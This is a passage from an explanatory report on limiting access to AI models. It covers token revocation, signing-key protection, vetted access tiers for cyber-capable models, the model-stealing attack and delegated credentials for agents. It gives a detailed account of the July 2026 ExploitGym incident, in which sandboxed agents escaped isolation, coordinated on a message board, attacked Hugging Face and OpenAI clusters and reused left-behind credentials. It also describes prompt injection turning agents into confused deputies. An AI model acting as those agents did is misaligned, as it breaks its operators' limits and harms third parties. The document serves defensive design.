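*Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) proposes a way to revoke tokens without an online check. The issuer signs a statement that a token is no longer valid, and servers that have the statement reject the token. Kuri designed the system for disaster zones and other places with unreliable networks. A server that hasn't received the statement will still accept the token, so the method offers little to a laboratory whose partners need a working network to reach the model.

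Macaroons let the laboratory revoke access more precisely than Microsoft did. It can create a separate random root key for each macaroon and store the key in a database under the macaroon's identifier. Deleting that entry cancels the partner's macaroon and every narrower one made from it, but doesn't affect the other 11 partners. To cut off only the contractor, the service can reject any macaroon with 07fb in its chain, provided the partner hasn't used the same project line for someone else.

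Even when tokens expire quickly, the partner's program has to prove its identity each time it renews one. If it does so with a permanent password in a settings file, a developer can publish that password as easily as an API key. Workload identity removes the need to store a permanent secret. The cloud provider running the program gives it a signed, short-lived statement of its identity, which the laboratory accepts in exchange for a token. An intruder on the machine can still request that statement.

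### The key that makes the tokens

Restrictions don't stop someone who has the signing key, as Storm-0558 did. Binding tokens to their holders probably wouldn't have stopped the group either, because it could have made tokens bound to its own keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends several other measures that would have helped.

One way to guard against forged tokens is to record every token at issue and reject any that isn't in the record. This check would have caught the tokens that Microsoft's system accepted but Microsoft had never issued. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Google rebuilt its identity system to work this way as far as possible after attackers broke into the company in 2009. The check works only if someone who steals the signing key can't also write to the record, so the laboratory should keep the two on separate systems with different administrators.

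The Board also suggests separate keys for each customer. If the laboratory has 12 signing keys and someone steals one, the thief can forge tokens for only one customer. Keeping the keys in isolated hardware makes them harder to steal.

Frequent replacement limits how long a stolen key is useful. The Board gives monthly replacement as an example, and under that schedule the 2016 key would have been useless years before the intrusion. Replacing 12 keys monthly means 144 replacements a year, so the laboratory should automate the work and set an alert for any overdue key. Short-lived tokens make replacement easier, because if every token expires within an hour, the laboratory can retire the old key an hour after introducing the new one. But if a partner has a token valid until 2051, the laboratory must either keep the old key until then or break the partner's access.

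### What model providers offer their customers

Amazon's cloud has long let customers sign each request instead of sending a secret with it. The customer's program derives a signing key from its secret key by a chain of HMACs, much as in a macaroon, with the date, region and service as the messages. It then signs the request with the derived key. As the Board notes, someone who intercepts the request can't use it for anything else. But the original secret can still leak, and it remains valid until the customer replaces it.

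Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, accepts requests signed this way. In July 2025 Amazon also introduced simpler API keys for Bedrock. Short-term keys last up to 12 hours, while customers can create long-term keys that never expire. Google's cloud supports workload identity for programs that run elsewhere. It uses the OAuth token exchange standard to exchange a statement from the other cloud for a Google token, which normally lasts an hour.

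OpenAI and Anthropic introduced narrower API keys in 2024. An OpenAI customer can create a key for one project and restrict which operations it allows. Anthropic lets customers divide their account into workspaces, each with its own keys and spending limits. A leaked key of either kind exposes less than xAI's did, but it is still a bearer credential that can remain valid for months.

With project or workspace keys, a customer who wants to give a contractor one hour's access has to create a new key and remember to cancel it. The customer can avoid this by running a small forwarding service that alone has the provider's key and accepts macaroons from everyone else. However, the service becomes an attractive target, and the provider's logs will show all its queries under a single name.

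## Deciding who may query a restricted model, and how much each may take

A macaroon can limit a contractor to 200,000 tokens a day, but someone at the laboratory still has to decide whether he should have access and whether 200,000 is a sensible limit. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to make these decisions on a large scale, because their newest models had become very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Security teams want these models to fix the flaws before attackers can exploit them. Attackers would send many of the same requests, so the companies also have to consider who is asking.

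### How Anthropic admits defenders

At first, Anthropic itself chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to release to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would get access. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got it. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

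That criterion measures how much an organisation needs the model, not how well it protects its logins, so the new members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access.

Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers. These loosen the model's safeguards on hacking but not on other subjects, such as biology. Glasswing members move to the highest tier. This table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

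| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Authorized attacks on an organisation's own systems | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
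| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic also asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs proof such as a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof can instead show that it has been a registered business for at least a year, advertises its testing services, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. Firms in this tier must also attest that they run background checks, control outgoing network traffic and use company devices. An attestation is only the firm's word, but it gives Anthropic grounds to remove a firm that lied.

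After approval on Anthropic's developer platform, an administrator must attach the tier to a workspace before anyone gets access. A workspace is a division of the customer's account with its own members, and the administrator can't choose the default one that everyone uses. Every administrator counts towards the organisation's limit of 75 or 25 places, which makes sense because administrators could add themselves at any time. If the organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone.

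### How OpenAI admits defenders

OpenAI started with a wider group. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, and by April the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to rely on objective criteria, such as identity checks, because the company didn't think it was practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

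The programme, now part of a product suite called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and makes some general models refuse less often. Daybreak Red is for organisations and adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work. Using the newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval, and OpenAI accepts requests to it only from agreed network addresses.

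OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how much the tiers differ. On an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. So for the riskiest work, moving from Blue to Red mattered far more than getting into the programme. The test measured whether the models would comply rather than how good their work was, and it didn't cover the everyday defensive tasks Blue is meant for.

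OpenAI also leaves the looser safeguards off by default, even for approved users. A program has to select them in each request; otherwise, the newer models apply their standard safeguards. A customer's help-desk chatbot therefore can't start writing exploits merely because the company's security team has Daybreak access. Tymshare repaired its compiler in a similar way, by letting it choose which of its two authorities to use.

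### A physical key for each person

In 2026 OpenAI tightened the sign-in rules for individual members several times. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) required people using its most permissive models to turn on stronger account protection from 1 June. In July OpenAI said these users would also need a hardware-backed passkey by 1 September or go back to the default models (Mitchell, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, 2026). It later gave existing members until 1 October.

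A hardware-backed passkey is a private key that never leaves the physical security key that stores it. When a member registers a device, OpenAI checks a signed statement identifying the device's model. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, since software may copy it to other devices. Organisations follow a separate procedure, and in May OpenAI let them attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing.

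This rule targets stolen and resold accounts. A criminal could buy the device along with the password, but the seller would then no longer have the device and couldn't sell the same account to anyone else. OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the protection or add a new sign-in method, so a helpdesk employee can't let an impostor in. But a member who loses every device and recovery key may lose the account for good.

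Identity checks can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue access from the affected individuals, who had to apply again. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the company doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

### The guess that reached Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private Discord chat had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement (summarised in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). One member had access through a job as an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its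 report. Members had reportedly avoided anything to do with hacking and, according to Tom's Hardware, gave the model only simple tasks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Tech Brew (2026) noted that the company had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* adds that the activity appeared to involve an outside development platform, not Anthropic's main customer interface. The press accounts rest on Bloomberg's reporting and a short company statement, both issued while the investigation was still open.

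The reports also differ on what the group guessed. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says the group guessed the model's web address. In *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Underhill (2026) quotes a security executive who said the users had reportedly just changed a model name. In both versions, they guessed a name, and the system they were using treated the correct name as permission to use the model.

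The same thing could happen at our laboratory. Suppose a contractor has a login for testing the laboratory's older models. Each request he sends contains his login and the name of a model. The service checks that the login is valid and runs the named model, without checking whether the login covers that model. The login therefore gives him ambient authority over every model on the service, and he can query the restricted model if he learns its name.

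People choose model names that are easy to remember, which also makes them easy to guess. If the laboratory's names combine one of 50 likely words, one of 10 version numbers and one of 30 dates, there are 15,000 possibilities, and a script trying ten a second would get through all of them in 25 minutes. A long random name would be practically impossible to guess, but it would be a bearer credential, with the same weaknesses as an API key.

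The remedy is a capability for one person and one model, which the service checks on every request. Both companies' customer services now work roughly like this. OpenAI tells its users that selecting a model does not grant access to it. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, a request for a restricted model from the wrong workspace gets a 404 ("not found") error. A misspelt name produces the same error, so someone guessing names can't tell when a guess is correct. But the April access reportedly went through a vendor's system, and a check on the developer's main service doesn't help if a vendor can reach the model some other way. Our laboratory should send its vendors' requests through the same check as everyone else's.

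| What happens | Service that needs a login and a name | Service that needs a capability for one person and one model |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor with access to another model guesses the name | It answers | It refuses |
| A contractor's assignment ended last month, but nobody closed his login | It answers | It refuses, if the capability had an end date |
| A permitted user sends a friend her login details | It answers | It refuses, if the capability works only with her hardware key |
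| A permitted user types in her friend's questions | It answers | It answers |

The last row may matter most in practice. It isn't clear from Bloomberg's account whether the contractor's job covered Mythos Preview itself. If it did, the capability would have worked for the contractor, and only the colleagues' own requests would have failed. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and called a leak "bound to happen". The 0.1% yearly chance of compromise assumed earlier for each person supports his view, since the chance that at least one of 3,000 people lets somebody in is then 95% in a year. If our laboratory's 12 partners each have 25 users, the chance is 26%.

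If each person has her own capability, the laboratory can use the log to trace strange requests to her account and cancel her capability without cutting off her colleagues. It has to notice the requests first, and questions at all hours or on subjects far from her job would be a reason to ask her about them.

### Admitted users who take too much

Some customers use a model within the rules of their account and still take more than the developer intended. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, requires many answers but can be done without breaking into the developer's systems. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

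Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of under 700 per account. An enthusiastic programmer could use that many in a few weeks, so a quota strict enough to stop these accounts would also stop many honest customers. Even a strict quota might not work, because it limits neither the number of accounts nor the time available. With a limit of 100 exchanges a month each, 24,000 accounts could still collect 2.4 million a month and reach 16 million in under seven months.

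Price isn't much of a barrier either. Mythos 5.2, a later model in the Mythos series, costs $40 per million output tokens. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, 16 million answers would cost $640,000, which is under 1% of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The distiller would still have to pay to train its own model.

Making accounts hard to get changes the calculation. Our laboratory gives each of its 12 partners 10,000 queries a day. One partner would need more than four years to make 16 million queries, and all 12 together would need 133 days. A partner can't open another thousand accounts, because the laboratory knows each partner as a company and has signed a contract with it. The quota should therefore apply to the partner as a whole, however many credentials it creates for its staff and contractors.

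This protection disappears if a partner builds a public chatbot on the model, because anyone can then use the partner's quota. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of service that a verified security firm might offer its customers. In a managed service, the firm's own staff operate the model and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic accepts applications for both, but constrained products require Defense Access. It doesn't yet allow the third kind, a product in which customers can write prompts. OpenAI bars its Daybreak members from extending their access to customers. The companies made these rules to control who can use a model's hacking abilities, but the rules also keep distillers from getting the raw answers they need.

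A service with millions of public accounts has to look for groups of accounts under common control. These accounts may share a payment card or a network, or send prompts from the same template at the same times. Suppose 2,000 accounts each send 22 questions a day. No single account stands out, but if they all use the same template, somebody is collecting 44,000 answers a day. The service can then count all 2,000 accounts against one quota. Students at a university also share a network and may share a homework question, so the service should review a match before anyone loses access. A careful distiller can vary all of these signs, so this method is much less reliable than knowing who the customers are.

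### Stealing a layer through the front door

A quota on queries also treats all answers as about equally revealing. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this can be badly wrong. They copied the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in queries.

The final layer uses a table of weights to turn the model's internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The table has one column for each number in the list. To see why the scores reveal the table, suppose a model has four tokens and an internal list of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the two columns of its table are (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1). The four scores are always *a* times the first column plus *b* times the second.

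| *a*, *b* (hidden from the user) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| 2, 5 | 2, 5, 7, −1 |

The third row of scores is −0.2 times the first plus 2.6 times the second. However many more prompts the attacker tries, every new row is some mixture of those two, so he learns that the internal list has two numbers. He also learns the table, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. The method is the same for a real model, but he needs thousands of rows.

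OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let users raise the score of any token they chose. The attacker could raise an unlikely token's score until it appeared among the top few, then use its probability to work out the original score, correcting for the increase. Repeating this across the vocabulary recovered every score. Each feature was useful to honest programmers, but combining them exposed model weights, as in the composition problem inside the weight enclave.

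If our laboratory's model has an internal list of 10,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, its final layer has about 1.3 billion weights, or 0.3% of the model. Nobody can run that layer by itself, but it reveals the model's width, which companies often keep secret. Carlini and colleagues also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. The weight service's query facet avoids the attack by returning only text, since the 12 partners don't need scores.

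### Giving each request less of the model

The limits described so far control access to one model with all its abilities. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, propose applying least privilege inside the model. They define a request's privilege as the set of internal computations the model can carry out while answering it. A partner that wants translations would get a version of the model that can't do some of the computation behind its chemistry answers, although all partners share the same weights.

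Their method replaces a table of weights *W* with the product of two narrower tables, *B* and *A*. The service can then use only part of that product:

W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

Here Bᵢ is the *i*-th column of *B*, Aᵢ is the *i*-th row of *A*, and *g* is the privilege level. Each term is a simple table the same size as *W*. At the highest privilege level, the sum equals or closely approximates the original table.

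For example, let B₁ be (2, 1), A₁ be (1, 1), B₂ be (0, 1) and A₂ be (1, −1). With *g* = 2, the input (3, 1) produces (8, 6). With *g* = 1, it produces (8, 4), as does any other input whose two numbers add up to 4. The second output is always half the first when *g* = 1, so no prompt can make the table produce (8, 6). The table's rank is the number of independent directions available, and *g* limits this number.

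Dropping terms from a trained model damages it badly, so Rauba and colleagues train it further. At each step they improve both the full version and a version with a randomly chosen lower rank. In the finished system, a monitor gathers information about a request, an allocator uses that information to choose *g*, and an enforcer runs the model at that level.

They tested this on two small open models. On Pythia-1B, they used puzzles such as checking whether a string of brackets balances. Accuracy fell as they lowered the rank, most of all on the hardest puzzles. They then compared rules for choosing the rank. One rule started with a low rank and raised it only when the model was uncertain. It reached the target accuracy with a lower average rank than always using the full model, though it sometimes had to run the model several times.

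The experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, come closer to what a laboratory wants. Rauba and colleagues lowered the rank in selected parts of the network, which reduced the model's exam scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, while its scores in other subjects held up. They also trained probes to detect the suppressed knowledge inside the model, and these mostly failed at low rank. This is some evidence that the model had lost the ability and wasn't just declining to answer.

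Our laboratory's model is about 500 times the size of the larger one, and nobody knows whether its dangerous abilities sit in parts that the laboratory could switch off separately. Planning an attack on a computer network draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Rauba and colleagues warn that people may be able to recover suppressed abilities with clever prompts or further training, and that the method doesn't guarantee safety by itself.

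Raising the rank when the model is uncertain also suits efficiency better than security, because the allocator would grant more of the model in response to a difficult question about making a pathogen. A laboratory would have to set a ceiling in each partner's credential and let the allocator vary the rank only below it. Changes to the ceiling need the same protection as changes to any other permission.

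### Filters and weaker models

Developers already have two simpler ways to limit what users can get from a model. They can add a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous, or they can serve a less capable model. Anthropic does both with Fable 5, the public model it released in June. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 blocks some risky requests about hacking and biology and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

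| Method | What limits a harmful request that gets past the filters | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier in front of the full model | Only the model's own refusals | It blocks some legitimate work |
| Weaker model for everything | The weaker model's abilities | Honest users get worse answers on every subject |
| Full model at lower rank | Whatever abilities remain at that rank | Tests have covered only small models |

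A classifier leaves the model's dangerous abilities in place, so one missed request can expose them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A request that gets past Fable's safeguards reaches the same model that Anthropic's vetted users have. If a classifier misses one harmful request in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent, someone who tries 1,000 variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic can watch for people who keep trying, so a classifier works much better when the service links attempts to an account and can suspend it.

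OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber extra training to refuse less, which has a different drawback because it produces another set of weights to guard. Anyone who stole those weights wouldn't need to retrain the model to weaken its refusals.

A weaker model is probably the best choice for most of the laboratory's partners. A partner's credential determines which model it gets, so a cleverly worded request can't change the decision, and the laboratory doesn't have to predict which questions are dangerous. Before giving a partner the restricted model, the laboratory should ask whether the partner has tried the weaker one and what the partner couldn't do with it. Anthropic similarly requires applicants for Specialized Access to explain what they can't accomplish in the tier below.

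### Who is left out

Access tiers let developers influence which organisations can defend themselves, which is why Axios calls the developers kingmakers. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, while Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Even if only 100,000 did, Glasswing reached just 0.2% of them. A test based on attacks that could affect 100 million people also favours large organisations and would exclude a town hospital, even though criminals attack hospitals too. According to Tech Brew, the Discord group had access to Mythos Preview before CISA, the American government's cyber defence agency, did.

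The newer tiers are more open, since individuals can apply and Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days. But someone who founded a testing firm six months ago still can't show a year of registration, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. This concern is reasonable, but it can exclude defenders because of their government's conduct. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access together with the US government, which may worry applicants elsewhere. Governments can also interrupt access after approval. Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 under a US export control directive and later restored it for a set of US organisations.

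Applicants have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Some secrecy is justified, because a fraudster could use a detailed explanation to prepare a better application. But the laboratory could publish its criteria, tell rejected applicants which one they failed, and have someone who didn't make the decision hear appeals. It could also compare approval rates by country and organisation size. Rauba and colleagues similarly warn that a company could use their method for discriminatory tiers or hidden censorship that users would struggle to detect.

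Approved users give up some privacy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check among OpenAI's requirements for individuals. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. A security team's records may describe unfixed flaws in its own software, which would make them valuable to a thief. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the records on infrastructure they control. Our laboratory could keep the full text for 30 days and only the counts after that. Once it has checked someone's passport, it can record the result and delete the scan.

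Many defenders don't need direct access to a restricted model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a service that runs the model on a customer's code and returns a list of vulnerabilities with suggested patches. The service works like a facet in that the customer can't ask it for an attack on someone else, so the developer can offer it to far more people than it could vet for direct access. The service still has to check whose code it is scanning, because a list of unpatched flaws in another company's software would help an attacker.

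## Giving AI agents inside the laboratory their own narrow access

AI agents inside our laboratory need limits on their access, just as partners and customers do. These agents are models that run commands and call tools on their own until they finish a task, and staff use them to write code, run experiments and analyse results. The easiest way to give an agent the access it needs is to run it under the account of whoever started it.

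### Why agents strain least privilege

Suppose our researcher asks an agent to redraw a chart. If it runs under her account, it can also query the restricted model and read the results of every evaluation she has access to. The plotting script she downloaded earlier had the same ambient authority, but it followed fixed instructions that somebody could read in advance. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, so nobody can tell from its code what access it will need, and 90 days of logs from earlier tasks are a poor guide to the next one.

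Agents also work in much larger numbers than people. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in one set of experiments in July 2026. Administrators can't approve that many accounts by hand, which tempts them to give all the agents in a cluster the same credential.

Agents also read web pages, files and messages from other agents. Any of these can contain instructions, and a model may follow them as if they came from its user. The agent then becomes a confused deputy, using its user's permissions on behalf of whoever wrote the text. Tallam regards every agent that acts for a chain of people and programs as a potential confused deputy.

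### The July 2026 incidents

OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden string. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and lacked the safeguards included in the versions OpenAI gives customers. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

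Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to an improvised message board in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They seem to have done so more to learn how ExploitGym scored their answers than to steal the correct ones. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check they were trying to fool.

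METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

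On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. From there they reached tokens for the services that store secrets and manage cloud identities. They used this access to create public entry points in OpenAI's cloud, which may have opened a small part of its internal systems to internet traffic. METR didn't investigate these events, so the evidence for them comes only from OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, all connected with tests by the security firm Irregular.

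### Which permissions made this possible

The agents exploited several previously unknown software flaws. Permission rules could not have removed those flaws, but the agents' permissions determined how much access each flaw gave them. The last column of this table lists possible ways to have narrowed each permission.

| Access the agents had or found | What they could do with it | A narrower arrangement |
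|---|---|---|
| A shared service for installing software packages | Leave messages for agents in other runs | A separate, read-only set of packages for each run |
| That service's own internet connection | Reach the internet through the service | Packages that staff download in advance |
| 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, exposed online | Write to the platform as those users | Short-lived tokens bound to the user's device |
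| Credentials on Hugging Face's servers | Move from one server to whole clusters | A credential that covers only that server's work |
| Administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster | Reach tokens for secrets and cloud identities | Tokens stored where the cluster's administrators can't read them |

The package service was a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler. It had internet access so that it could download packages, and the agents got it to send other requests on their behalf. The rule that agents had no internet access was correct as written, and so was the access list on our laboratory's weight file.

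OpenAI had also given many agents one shared credential for the service. After the service failed in early July, the company removed that credential from new runs, but the agents had a new message board within three days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the service accepted some requests without credentials. METR adds that posting required only the minimal permissions for installing packages, because the service didn't keep users' activity separate. So even if a laboratory limits each agent's permissions to what its task needs, agents that use the same service can still have a way to work together.

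There is a little evidence that narrow permissions helped. One agent obtained a Hugging Face server's temporary credentials and tried to use them to read secrets from the wider cluster. The cluster denied the request because the credentials covered little beyond the server itself. However, a credential on another server could be used to read a secret that gave access to a whole cluster.

### What OpenAI changed, and what it cost

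OpenAI removed the package service from the agents' environment. In August it announced stronger isolation, which puts risky code written by models behind two independent layers of network controls that the code can't alter. The riskiest work can't reach the internet, even indirectly through another service. The company also removed other shared services and cut back on permanent privileges. It moved the weights of the model behind most of the attack into restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

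OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each case before letting the work resume. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. New monitoring of agents' actions and reasoning uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so a laboratory that runs its agents on 1,000 accelerators would need about 200 more.

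Narrower access caused only part of the delays. Stronger sandboxes, monitoring and alignment checks also contributed, and OpenAI hasn't published separate figures for each. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company denied the new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also found signs that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might have critical hacking abilities.

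### One chain, from researcher to worker

Our laboratory can avoid shared credentials by following these rules:

- Each agent has its own identity, which records who started it and for which task.
- It gets capabilities for that task only, and doesn't inherit its user's account.
- The capabilities expire when the task ends, or at a set time if that comes first.
- An agent can pass on only access that it received, and only if its own credential allows it to pass on access at all.

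Suppose the newest version of the restricted model scores worse than the previous one on two reading tests, and our researcher wants to know why. She starts an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among other agents. It starts ten worker agents, five for each test.

| | Researcher | Orchestrator | Each worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the restricted model | 20,000 a day | 5,000 in total | 500 in total |
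| Test results it can read | All 40 tests | The two reading tests | One reading test |
| Where it can write | Her project's folders | One report folder | One file |
| Passing access on | Allowed | Allowed, to workers only | Not allowed |
| Latest expiry | End of the project | 18:00 today | 14:00 today |

1. The researcher signs in and describes the job. The laboratory's identity service creates an identity for the orchestrator and gives it the capabilities in the second column.
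2. The orchestrator makes a narrower credential for each worker, perhaps by adding restrictions to a macaroon.
3. A worker requests the results of its test. The storage service checks every link from the researcher to the worker, finds that each had this access and that nothing has expired, and sends the file.
4. The worker writes its findings to its own file and stops. Its credential expires, although 14:00 is still an hour away.

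Tallam defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of all the sets of capabilities along the chain:

worker's authority = researcher's access ∩ orchestrator's access ∩ worker's access

If the orchestrator mistakenly lists a third test in a worker's credential, the worker still can't read that test, because the orchestrator never had access to it. The same rule prevents our researcher, who may no longer read the weights, from getting them through an agent that can read them, because her own access is part of the intersection.

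Suppose someone has hidden text in the test results with an instruction to send the results of all 40 tests to an outside address. A worker that obeys can't carry it out, because it has access to only one test and has no network connection. But it could copy the instruction into its findings, which the orchestrator reads. The orchestrator has more access than the worker, so the laboratory should set the orchestrator's limits on the assumption that a worker will mislead it.

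When an agent's access expires, any credentials it leaves behind must expire or be deleted too. On 9 July, agents at OpenAI obtained access tokens for the package service that were valid for a year, though many of their runs ended within days. Ten days later, agents in a separate run regained administrator access to that service using key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. The laboratory should therefore delete an agent's working files, or at least search them for credentials, when it cancels the agent's access.

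None of these agents needs access to the weights. The experiments they write and run stay outside the weight enclave, and any queries they make to the model through the weight service count towards their users' quotas.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

The Agent Identity Protocol, which Prakash published in March 2026, puts a chain like this into a single token. The first block names the person or system that started the work and sets the permitted operations, a spending limit, an expiry time and the number of times agents may pass the access on. Every agent that delegates adds a signed block that identifies the recipient, narrows the access and states the purpose. A service rejects the whole token if any block would widen the access set by earlier blocks. The last agent can add a record of its result and costs, so an auditor can follow the job from request to outcome.

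An agent that exists for only a few minutes doesn't need an entry in a central register, because its public key can serve as its name. This makes it practical to give thousands of agents their own identities.

Prakash's prototype rejected all 600 attacks in a test covering six kinds of attack. It caught two kinds, exceeding the limit on delegation and evading the audit record, only because the token contained the whole chain. In a trial with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a job that took about 2.7 seconds.

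Checking an agent's identity takes almost no time. The security result is narrow, since Prakash chose the attacks and aimed them at the protocol. The attacks didn't test what happens when an agent with a valid token follows bad instructions, or when it finds a flaw in the service that checks the token. The protocol also depends on services requiring a token. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through MCP, a widely used standard. The scan found that none required authentication.

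### Working out what a vague request needs

In the chain above, somebody had to decide that the job needed two tests and 5,000 queries. People rarely spell out what a job needs. Veski and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the salary of a project's lead. An agent has to look up who leads the project and then consult the personnel records, but the request mentions neither step.

Their system, CAPMAS, chooses the permissions before any agent starts work. A small model turns the request and the description of each available permission into lists of numbers. It is trained to give similar lists to requests and permissions that belong together. CAPMAS picks the closest matches, up to a fixed limit, removes any that the user doesn't have, and puts the rest into a macaroon. Text that an agent reads later can't add permissions, which is an advantage over letting the agent request whatever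 it decides it needs.

Veski and colleagues tested CAPMAS on two existing datasets, ASTRA and XLAM, and on collections of more than 3,100 operations. It found all the permissions a request needed in about 90% of cases, in under 20 milliseconds. It also cut unnecessary permissions by 99.5% compared with giving agents everything the user has. If a user had access to 3,100 operations and a request needed only a few, the agent would still get about 15 unnecessary ones.

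If our laboratory's agents start 1,000 tasks a day, the other 10% would be about 100 tasks without some of the access they need. The laboratory could raise the limit on matches to cover more of these tasks, but then every agent would also get more access that it doesn't need. Even the right permission can be too broad. For example, permission to read personnel records could reveal everyone's salary.

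CAPMAS also assumes that agents may misunderstand a request or attempt something destructive, but that the code around them passes on tokens correctly and doesn't forge identities. In July, OpenAI's agents forged credentials after taking a signing key from the package service. A laboratory that adopts CAPMAS would need to keep its signing keys on machines that agents can't reach, and test whether agents can get to them.

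### Agents that pool their permissions

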